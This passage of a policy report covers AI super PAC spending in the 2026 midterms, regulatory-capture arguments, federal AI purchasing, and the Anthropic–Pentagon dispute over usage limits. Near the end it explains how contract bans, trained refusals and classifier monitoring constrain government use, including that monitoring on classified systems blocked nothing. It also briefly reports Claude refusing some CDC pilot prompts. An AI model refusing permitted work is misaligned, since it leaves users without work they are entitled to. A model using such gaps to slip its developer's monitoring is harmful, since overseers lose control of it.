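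The contractor ban does not cover executives' own money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). The FEC filing that disclosed the gift appeared in mid-July, after the group's most expensive race, the June primary in New York. A few days later Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million for the non-profit, with the same restriction, which now explicitly covered state and local elections too.

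On the available evidence, the claim that Anthropic paid for candidates' ads is wrong, but restricting its money to public education matters less than it seems. Money for education frees a group's other donations for politics and raises the legal limit on its political spending. Lawyers usually read the tax rule as requiring a non-profit to keep political activity below half of its spending, so each dollar spent on education permits almost another dollar on elections. Some "education" also looks very like campaigning. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him, which is not legally the same as asking them to vote for him.

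Most of the group's other donors are harder to identify because, as a non-profit, it can keep their names private. By the end of June it said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That leaves more than $60 million from others.

### What the campaign groups spent and won

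Public First's main opponent, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in funding. It supports light regulation and a single national law that would override state rules. Its best-known donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Early coverage such as *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI's Future* (Urwin, 2025) listed OpenAI itself as a funder of such groups, but the large gifts on record come from the Brockmans personally.

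Campaign spending totals vary with the counting method. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, while *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives $72.3 million, based on FEC reports up to 6 November. By Gage's count, groups calling for tougher rules outspent the industry's allies by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, which complicates the view that public opinion defeated corporate money.

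| Network | Known donors | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; the Brockmans, $25 million | Lost all three competitive races on Gage's list; won mainly in safe seats |
| Public First | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic, $40 million to the non-profit, not for elections | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | For Guardrails, AI industry employees and teachers' unions | Every candidate they targeted lost |
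| Meta's groups | Meta | Mostly state races, outside the federal totals |

Counts of federal campaign spending can miss large sums, such as the money Meta has planned for state races. In 2025 the company set up one super PAC for California and another for other states, then added two more, one for each party. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million through the four, starting with legislative races in Texas and Illinois. That is close to the total the AI super PACs spent on congressional races.

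Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the state's frontier AI law, attracted more of the federal campaign money, for and against, than anyone else. Stan puts Leading the Future's spending against him at more than $8.1 million and Public First's spending for him at about $15 million. Bores came second in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat, losing to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's allies had defeated Bores, perhaps as a warning to other legislators, but the winner had similar views. Three days after the primary, Fortune (2026) observed that AI companies had received very little in return for their spending across 35 elections.

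After that, the networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's biggest exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham ($3.2 million in the FEC data that Gage uses). Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The network was also on the losing side in House races in Montana and North Carolina.

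Public First backed winning Democrats including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53. The one prominent Republican winner it backed was Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, one of the senators who later questioned Huang.

Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million. Even if it accounted for all $27.9 million in industry-side spending, roughly half of its original war chest remains unexplained. Some of it may have been pledges that donors never paid, and some may have funded staff and general advertising. But Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) recounts reporting by The Intercept that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

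### Win rates and influence

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concluded that the industry's groups failed while the safety groups "won big." The claim about the industry's groups is well supported, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The claim about the safety groups needs more care, because Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Public First backed candidates of both parties, and they largely won or lost along party lines, as they would have if it had spent nothing.

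The perfect record of the two groups that attack industry-friendly candidates is similarly hard to interpret. Gage reports 11 wins out of 11, but this counts Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten defeated candidates were Republicans, in a very bad year for the party. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the wave against Republicans.

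A group can also inflate its win rate by supporting candidates who are almost certain to win. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, advertised a 92% success rate. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went towards supporting candidates who lost.

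Yet White also explains that a group with an unimpressive win rate may still have had influence, because much of its power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of it. If a senator quietly drops a bill to avoid $10 million of attack ads, the group has succeeded without spending anything, and no filing will record it. Hashim expects November's results to end that fear, which could also end this kind of influence.

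It is also unclear what voters thought they were choosing. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. The same network paid for one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another promoting a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior." A candidate who wins on such a message has no mandate on AI, but may feel indebted to the advertisement's funders.

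Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and in an exit poll 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim still doubts that AI decided most votes outside some local contests. The poll result is compatible with that doubt, since a voter may care about AI and still vote for the party they would have chosen anyway.

The legislation Congress passes will be a better measure of whether the spending worked. Leading the Future wants a federal law that overrides state laws, and CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) describes the firms' spending as a bet on shaping bills already under development. Hashim predicts mandatory testing, government approval for the most powerful models and only a narrow override of state law. If Congress passes something like that, the industry's campaign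 money will have failed at its main purpose. A broad override with weak testing requirements would suggest that the money worked despite the losses.

### Influence without campaign money

Firms can shape rules without funding election campaigns. They can influence which problems officials consider urgent and supply expertise that a government lacks. They can also fund research, so that many of the academics officials might consult have worked with the industry or hope to.

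For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how AI companies influence policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and the management of information in nine. Seven experts mentioned the companies' prestige and seven mentioned influence over the media, with some overlap between the two groups. Their main fear was that regulatory capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. The interviews show what informed people worried about in 2024, but they cannot show which channel works best, because an interviewee can mention a channel without having seen it change a rule, and 17 people are a small sample.

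Later research has looked more at records than opinions. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory examined the committee drafting technical standards for the EU's AI Act and found that more than half of its 143 members came from companies or consultancies. Standards need engineers, and most of the relevant ones work in industry, so the figure does not prove bad faith. But a company that meets the standards is generally presumed to comply with the law, so the people who write them have a lot of say over what the law requires in practice.

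The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) makes the broadest case against the industry. It counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and secretive non-profits before the midterms, and argues that a tiny group is drowning out everyone else. Its comparison with cryptocurrency, oil and pharmaceuticals is reasonable. It is less convincing when it treats the donors as one bloc, since OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive funded opposing sides. Two rich factions arguing in public probably give legislators more arguments to consider than one would, though neither necessarily represents people who oppose data centres near their homes.

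Some lobbying campaigns imitate grassroots support. Build American AI, a non-profit allied with Leading the Future, promoted a list of more than 500,000 supporters. Transformer found that the group had spent at least $500,000 on advertisements to recruit them, or about a dollar per name. The supporters may well be sincere, but legislators who receive such a list should know how the group compiled it.

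### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In November 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay proposing a law that would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks and submit to outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block dangerous training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump whose own technology investments have drawn criticism, called the plan "regulatory capture."

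Sacks had made a similar charge in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering." The charge draws on a respectable idea, which the economist George Stigler set out in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), that established industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. A company worth a trillion dollars can afford evaluators and compliance lawyers, while a start-up training its first large model might not. Anthropic also markets itself as the careful developer, so a law that rewarded care would suit its brand. Its July statement asked for action against "distillation attacks," in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Such action may be good security policy, but it would also protect Anthropic's product.

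Amodei answered the earlier charge by saying that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. This is only partly persuasive, because a start-up that trains a rival to Claude is a competitor. His better answer was that Anthropic had supported SB 53, whose revenue threshold puts most of the cost on Anthropic and its largest rivals. The proposed waiting period would also be an odd way to protect the company with the strongest model, which would have to wait while others caught up.

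If a financial interest discredits Amodei's proposal, it also discredits that of Leading the Future's donors, who have money at stake too. Many of them would benefit from a law that overrode the states and required little. The experts in the 2024 study worried more about this kind of capture than about the kind Sacks describes.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter set a demanding standard of proof for claims of capture. An accuser should say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and caused the shift. Sacks's charge against Amodei's plan cannot meet that test yet, because nobody has enacted the plan. The charge is a prediction about what such a law would do, and its accuracy will depend heavily on the law's details.

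Anthropic's past positions offer some evidence about whether its support for regulation is sincere. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to remove powers in an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, that would have let the state act before a model caused harm. By July 2026 it wanted governments to be able to impose civil penalties and to slow or block dangerous models. Sceptics can point out that Anthropic came to support strict rules as it became one of the companies best able to afford them. Anthropic says the models became much more dangerous, and cites the thousands of serious software vulnerabilities that one of them found in 2026. Both changes happened over the same period, so the timing does not show which one explains the shift. The AI Now Institute criticises companies for moving in the opposite direction, from enthusiasm for regulation in 2023 to resistance later, which is harder to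 explain by growing danger.

The company's conduct once drafting starts would be better evidence of its motives. A self-interested company would probably support strict duties in public while its lobbyists sought exemptions in private, oppose a revenue threshold that spared smaller rivals, and want to choose and pay its own evaluators. A sincere one would accept evaluators chosen by the government and keep supporting the bill after amendments that hurt its own business. Lobbying reports don't show any of this because they omit the position a company took. Congressional committees could ask every frontier developer for the amendments it proposed and publish them side by side.

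## Buying AI systems and measuring the leverage it gives

The government also pays AI firms when its agencies buy their models. In a federal purchase, the agency should define a need, pick a type of contract, check the product's security, run a pilot, extend it to more staff and decide whether to renew, in that order. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did much of this out of order. It gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025 at a nominal price, and in October 2026 it was still preparing a competition between suppliers.

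### Defining the need and choosing a contract

A useful statement of need describes a task, such as summarising benefit claims with fewer than a set number of errors. An agency that names "Claude" or "ChatGPT" instead has chosen the supplier before anyone bids. Once an agency has stated its need, it has four main routes to a contract.

| Route | How it works | Speed | Competition | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
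| Ordinary contract | The agency invites bids under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main purchasing rulebook | Often many months for a large purchase | Strongest, and losing bidders can protest | Agencies publish most notices and awards |
| Other transaction agreement | The agency negotiates a deal outside that rulebook, often for a prototype | Usually faster | Looser, especially after the prototype | The public may learn little beyond the maximum value |
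| OneGov | The GSA negotiates one offer for the whole government, and agencies place orders | Fast | Several developers have offers, but an agency may not compare them | Headline prices are public, renewal terms often not |
| Resale | A company such as Palantir or Amazon supplies the model through its own product | Fastest if the reseller already has a contract | Mostly between resellers | Poor, since spending records name the reseller |

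Ordinary contracts can be very small. In February 2026 the State Department's consular bureau gave Anthropic an order for $18,960, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026). A losing bidder can delay a big purchase by up to 100 days by protesting to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which is a long time when a developer may replace its best model within a few months.

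Congress created other transaction agreements partly to attract companies that would not accept the usual accounting and intellectual property rules. If the Pentagon holds a competition for a prototype and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can award the production work without a second competition, even if that work is worth far more. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 that officials could not accurately track the agreements they awarded through industry consortia. GAO reported in 2025 that the Pentagon needed better data to assess whether other transaction agreements were effective.

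Resale can let a government use a model before it has a contract with the developer. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through Anthropic's partners in March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It signed an agreement with Anthropic itself four months later. Buying through partners saved time because they already had contracts and secure systems. However, anyone searching spending records for Anthropic's name could miss a Palantir product that includes Claude.

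### Security checks and pilots

Before staff can put government data into a model, officials must authorise the system that runs it. Civilian agencies mostly rely on FedRAMP, a programme that lets many agencies reuse one security review of a cloud service, and the Pentagon has its own scale of impact levels. In June 2025 the GSA and the Pentagon cleared Claude for FedRAMP High and impact levels 4 and 5, the top grades for unclassified data. Classified work needs further approvals. These reviews check data security, so a model can pass them and still give wrong answers.

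A short pilot with the scientists who will use a model is a cheap way to find wrong answers and problems such as refused prompts. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

The GSA also runs USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try models from several developers. It was free until September 2026, when the GSA began charging for it (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). Someone has to pay for the computing, but charging made it more expensive for agencies to compare models just as they faced their first real renewal decisions.

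### The Pentagon's agreements

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The ceiling is a weak indicator of what a firm will receive. OpenAI's was an "other transaction" agreement for prototypes, and the Pentagon committed just under $2 million when it made the award, about 1% of the maximum.

AI came into wide use at the Pentagon through GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. The platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon soon announced that it would add models from xAI and OpenAI. By May 2026, officials counted 1.3 million users out of roughly three million people with access. That figure includes anyone who tried the platform once, so it is a better measure of how many people have used it than of how much they rely on it.

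The Pentagon made new agreements for classified networks in 2026. *Anthropic vs Pentagon* dates Google's agreement to late April and reports that more than 950 Google employees signed an open letter against it. On 1 May the Pentagon announced deals with seven companies. Anthropic was not among them, as Robo Rhythms' *The Pentagon Just Picked Seven AI Vendors and Anthropic Wasn’t One* noted. Anthropic had refused an any-lawful-use clause, which would have let the Pentagon use Claude for anything the law allows. The seven deals gave the Pentagon fewer than seven frontier models to choose from, because the list included Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, which matter here mainly for chips, software and hosting.

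### When the dollar deals ran out

From August 2025 the GSA's OneGov programme offered agencies the leading chatbots for a dollar or less. Officials can buy without seeking rival quotes if an order is below a threshold, now $15,000 for most purchases, and orders this small fall far below it. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, covering about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

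| Product | First price | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency, until 30 September 2026 | Half off usage prices until the end of 2028, with no minimum order |
| Claude | $1, extended to 31 October 2026 | 40% off usage prices, with no minimum order |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | The same price, extended twice, now until 28 February 2027 |

Under the new deals for ChatGPT and Claude, agencies pay by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that OpenAI is also waiving a monthly licence fee of $15 per user. Google's deal has changed least. Will (2026) reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that an update to the GSA's website showed a second extension, and that Google would not comment on it.

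Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees who each use $20 of tokens a month at list prices. With a 40% discount, it would pay $1.44 million a year for something that used to cost a dollar. That is still well below the commercial price, so the rise doesn't show that developers are exploiting the agency. The bill is also hard to forecast. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) cites a warning from the research firm Forrester that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. A percentage discount also gives little protection if the developer raises its list price.

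The GSA has a good argument for OneGov. When dozens of agencies buy the same software separately, they pay different prices, accept different terms and fail to use the government's size to bargain. Cheap trials also let agencies learn what a tool is good for before committing to a long purchase. GSA (2026) claims savings of about $1.4 billion from the AI deals, or about $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees covered. But agencies saved that much only if they would otherwise have spent it, and few would have bought a licence for nearly every employee.

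Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the government loses its bargaining power by accepting the discounts. Federal purchasing rules include a warning to officials about "buying in", in which a company bids below cost and expects to recover the loss on later contracts. Employees who have spent a year building projects in one chatbot will not want to move them, and Tillipman told a webinar that losing a personal Claude account would be a reason to "weep".

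HHS is the clearest example so far. On 19 October 2026, with its cheap access about to expire, the department announced that it intended to award Anthropic a contract without competition. It said it required "continuity of the existing Claude deployment", according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). A short contract to avoid an interruption is defensible, and HHS says it will hold a competition later. But it also argued that only Claude could meet needs such as chat, drafting and summarising, even though the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, had begun moving its own chatbot from Claude to Gemini earlier in the year.

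### What the White House budget office requires

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued memo M-25-22 on buying AI. It covers contracts that agencies put out to bid from about October 2025, and older contracts they renew after that date. Under the memo, agencies should look beyond familiar suppliers and, where practical, test products before choosing one. Contracts have to guard against lock-in, where leaving a supplier costs so much that the customer stays whatever the price.

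The protections include clear licences and prices, the supplier's help in transferring knowledge, and the ability to move data and models elsewhere. Agencies also need to be able to monitor a system's performance after buying it. A supplier may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without explicit consent.

The first OneGov offers for ChatGPT and Claude predate the October start, which may help explain why agencies knew so little about renewal. A bigger gap is that M-25-22 exempts national security systems, so it did not require the Pentagon to plan an exit from Claude on its classified networks, where an exit turned out to be hardest. The Pentagon did issue its own guidance on intellectual property in AI programmes in August 2025. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes growing tension with developers later that year over intellectual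 property rights and how the Pentagon could use their systems.

### How much a $200 million contract matters to the seller

A buyer's leverage depends partly on how much of the seller's revenue it provides. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. That was at most 2% of the company's annualised revenue in August 2025, which was about $5 billion (a recent month's sales multiplied by 12). By February 2026, when the two sides fell out, annualised revenue was $14 billion and the maximum share was 0.7%. In April Anthropic put annualised revenue above $30 billion, which lowers the maximum share to about 0.3%. The share has probably fallen further since, given the valuation the company was seeking by the autumn.

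The same $100 million a year would be about 0.025% of the revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, which was just over $400 billion in 2025. xAI reportedly had revenue of $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, so a full $100 million a year would have increased its sales by about 23%. A contract of this size can therefore give the Pentagon real influence over a young company but almost none over Google.

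The ratio leaves out a lot. A security clearance takes a long time to obtain and can lead to other classified work. A Pentagon contract also reassures cautious customers such as banks, and many of Anthropic's customers and partners are defence contractors themselves. The ratio also leaves out investors. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reported that more than 200 of them had put over $60 billion into the company, half of it in the month before the dispute came to a head.

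Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court in March 2026 that the government's actions could reduce that year's revenue by billions of dollars. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most that the agreement could pay in a year. Anthropic was suing the government and so had reason to stress the damage, but the judge also concluded that the measures threatened to cripple the company. Most of the feared loss came from the attempt to stop contractors and other agencies from dealing with Anthropic, a power that ordinary customers don't have. Courts have disagreed about the measures, and an appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

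In the negotiations, the Pentagon seems to have had enough leverage to get Anthropic to agree to drop all but two of its restrictions on military use. Anthropic accepted the loss of the contract rather than give up those two.

### How much the Pentagon needed Claude

A buyer's leverage also depends on what it would lose without the supplier. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described a "whoa moment" when its leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become. Anthropic's Claude helped sort and analyse intelligence inside Maven, a system that Palantir runs for the military. Palantir's Maven-related contracts are potentially worth more than $1 billion, according to Fine Day Radio's *Military Resists Pentagon Order to Drop Popular AI Tool Despite Security Concerns*.

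In March 2026 the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and its contractors had to certify that they had stopped using them, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had reason to be confident because the department had already deployed OpenAI's models and planned to add Gemini next, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* (2026) reported. But Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated in an interview cited by Parameter that certifying replacements for classified networks could take 12 to 18 months.

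The Pentagon beat that estimate but seems to have missed its own target. Michael said in June that about two-thirds of the transition was complete, according to MeriTalk, which gave 29 September as the final deadline. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and moved Maven to other models, in a story carried by Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). A Korean summary of that story (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*) says the original plan was to finish by the end of August and that the work ran late because Claude was in so many systems.

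The switch took about seven months. No total cost has been made public, and invoices would not show much of the disruption. Staff went back to Excel for some searches of large datasets, and programmers lost Claude Code, the Anthropic software-writing tool that many of them relied on. Maven's developers had built prompts and workflows with Claude Code. Scientific American predicted that the change would be hardest for the most expert users, who had learned Claude's weaknesses and would have to learn those of a new model. Civilian agencies had similar trouble. When HHS cut off access in March, a Food and Drug Administration employee said the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts", according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*.

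The Pentagon was less dependent than its critics thought, since it replaced Claude within the year. But it had several rival suppliers and was willing to accept months of disruption. HHS was under the same presidential order to drop Claude and had at least one alternative. A court blocked the order on 26 March, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, and by October HHS was asking for more Claude. HHS is probably the better guide for most agencies, because few would choose to accept months of disruption.

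### Signs of a bad purchase

The most worrying deal is one with a very low opening price and no agreed renewal price. ProPublica reported in 2024, for example, that Microsoft had offered federal agencies free security upgrades for a limited period, and that many then began paying because leaving was too difficult. An agency can protect itself by fixing the later price, or at least a maximum, before the trial begins. Tillipman advises settling such terms while the agency can still walk away.

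Reliance on one supplier is harder to spot, because two contracts may provide the same model. An agency that buys Claude directly and also uses it through Palantir has two suppliers on paper, but a dispute with Anthropic could interrupt both. An agency that pays for several models also relies on one supplier if it builds every important process around one of them. It knows it can switch only if it has recently run its real work on a second model.

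The contract should also let the agency run its own tests on the model and repeat them after each update. Otherwise, the agency depends on the developer's results. Developers now release new versions every few weeks, so the version tested in a spring pilot may no longer be in use by autumn.

An exit plan should specify who owns the prompts, records and customised models, in what format the agency will receive them, and how long the old system will keep running. GAO found in 2024 that restrictive software licences had raised costs or limited choices at most of the agencies it examined, partly because some suppliers charged again for software that agencies wanted to move to another company's cloud. AI contracts could easily place similar restrictions on customised models.

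Auditors have found that agencies are slow to learn from one another. In 2023 GAO reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI, although it had been doing so for years. In January 2026 GAO recommended that the Pentagon, the GSA and two other large departments collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. The Pentagon's move away from Claude would be a good place to start, since other agencies could learn from it what leaving a supplier costs.

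## Agreeing what a government may do with a model it has bought

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over what the military could do with Claude, not over its price or quality. Developers usually set usage terms, which are conditions on what customers may do with their models. They can also build limits into the model itself or the software around it. Whether anyone can enforce a limit depends largely on whether it is in the terms, the model or the surrounding software.

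### Contracts, training and monitoring

A developer may not want an agency to use its model to identify everyone at a protest from phone location data. It can ban this use in the contract, train the model to refuse such requests, or run separate programs, called classifiers, that check incoming requests and flag or block the forbidden ones.

If a customer ignores a ban in a contract, the ban has no effect until the developer finds out. Restrictions trained into a model apply wherever it runs, but the model receives only the user's text and cannot check whether the user has a warrant. A developer can update its classifiers whenever it learns of a new way to evade them, provided it still has access to the system they run on.

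The August 2026 order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how these limits worked in commercial Claude and in Claude Gov, the version for national security customers.

| Limit | Who controls it | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on classified systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Both sides, through what they sign | Anthropic's general usage policy | A looser policy, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce |
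| Training | The developer, until it delivers the model | Makes Claude follow human values and intentions more reliably | Stays in the delivered model |
| Live monitoring | Whoever runs the software | Detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes | Recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see, and blocked nothing |

Once Claude Gov was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. The limits trained into the model were therefore the only ones that still worked without the Pentagon's cooperation. Anthropic had relaxed some of them because commercial Claude may refuse to handle classified material.

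The bans that caused the dispute were purely contractual. Anthropic would have learned of a breach only if someone, such as a contractor or whistleblower, had told it.

### The negotiation up to Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon did not object to the bans when it started using Claude Gov, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), a filing in its Washington lawsuit. But when the two sides began discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil in September 2025, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses."

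Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions. The court's order does not list these restrictions, but Anthropic's policy for defence work already allowed some military uses, including offensive cyber operations. The company kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means using weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision.

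Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who negotiated with Dario Amodei, later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic denies ever seeking to approve operations, and the judge found no evidence that it wanted any control beyond its usage policy. Anthropic may have meant the exception as a concession, but the Pentagon understandably disliked an arrangement that could require an officer to phone a software company in the middle of a battle.

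On 9 January Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand a general rule. His strategy memo for the Department of War (2026) gave officials 180 days, or until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that the department must use models free from usage policies "that may limit lawful military applications," so an exception for Anthropic would then have contradicted the department's strategy.

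Defense One (2026) interprets the memo as replacing a special, higher standard for AI with the legal standard that governs any use of force. The advantage is that commanders already know the rules, but the change assumes those rules are adequate for a technology that makes unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. Hegseth openly accepted some of that danger, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment means getting a model to do what people intend.

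Amodei set out his proposed limits in detail in an email on 15 January. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also had a moral reason, telling the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded." Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

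Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses or face penalties. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

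OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", one more than Anthropic had insisted on: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. The contract wording OpenAI published is weaker than this list.

The contract allows "all lawful purposes." It stops the Pentagon from using the model to direct autonomous weapons independently only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." The Pentagon's main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which is not the same as a human decision before every strike. The limit on high-stakes decisions also depends on existing requirements, so both clauses mostly restate rules the Pentagon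 already has to follow.

OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they exist today, so later changes could not loosen its limits. The published text only partly supports this. The sentence about testing cites the January 2023 version of the directive, but the sentence about human control gives no date. The missing date matters because President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days.

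The original surveillance terms barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with a list of existing laws. On 2 March, after criticism, OpenAI added a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. American law does not clearly forbid such purchases, so the addition probably binds the Pentagon more tightly than the law does.

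It still has gaps. The ban covers only "deliberate" tracking. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by two civil liberties groups in support of Anthropic, explains that the Pentagon might buy a worldwide dataset that includes Americans and not regard this as intentional collection about them. OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service, but neither of the two added sentences that OpenAI published mentions those agencies. The Intercept (2026) found that the company's shifting explanations raised further questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding.

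OpenAI runs its model in the cloud with its own classifiers, which it can update, and has security-cleared staff involved, an arrangement Anthropic lacked on classified systems. If this works as described, OpenAI has a much better chance of noticing a breach. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* describes speculation that OpenAI's safeguards were weaker than Anthropic's, or even toothless, but calling them toothless goes too far given this arrangement.

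The company also argues that a cloud model cannot power fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on the device. Keeping the model in the cloud makes such weapons harder to build but does not rule them out, since a model in a data centre could send targets to a connected drone.

For Google and xAI, the main public evidence is the Pentagon's description of its classified agreements. Levin's *AI and the DoD* lists eight companies that agreed to supply AI "for lawful operational use," including Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. That phrase alone adds no limits beyond the law, but the contracts may contain further terms, as OpenAI's does. Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which suggests that they did not push hard, but he was bargaining when he said it.

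| Firm | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Developer's own monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Contract banned mass surveillance | Contract banned lethal autonomous warfare | None that it could see |
| OpenAI | Bans deliberate tracking, including with bought data; probably stricter than the law | Mostly restates law and Pentagon policy | Runs its own classifiers in the cloud |
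| Google and xAI | No public limit beyond lawfulness in the Pentagon's description | The same | Not described |

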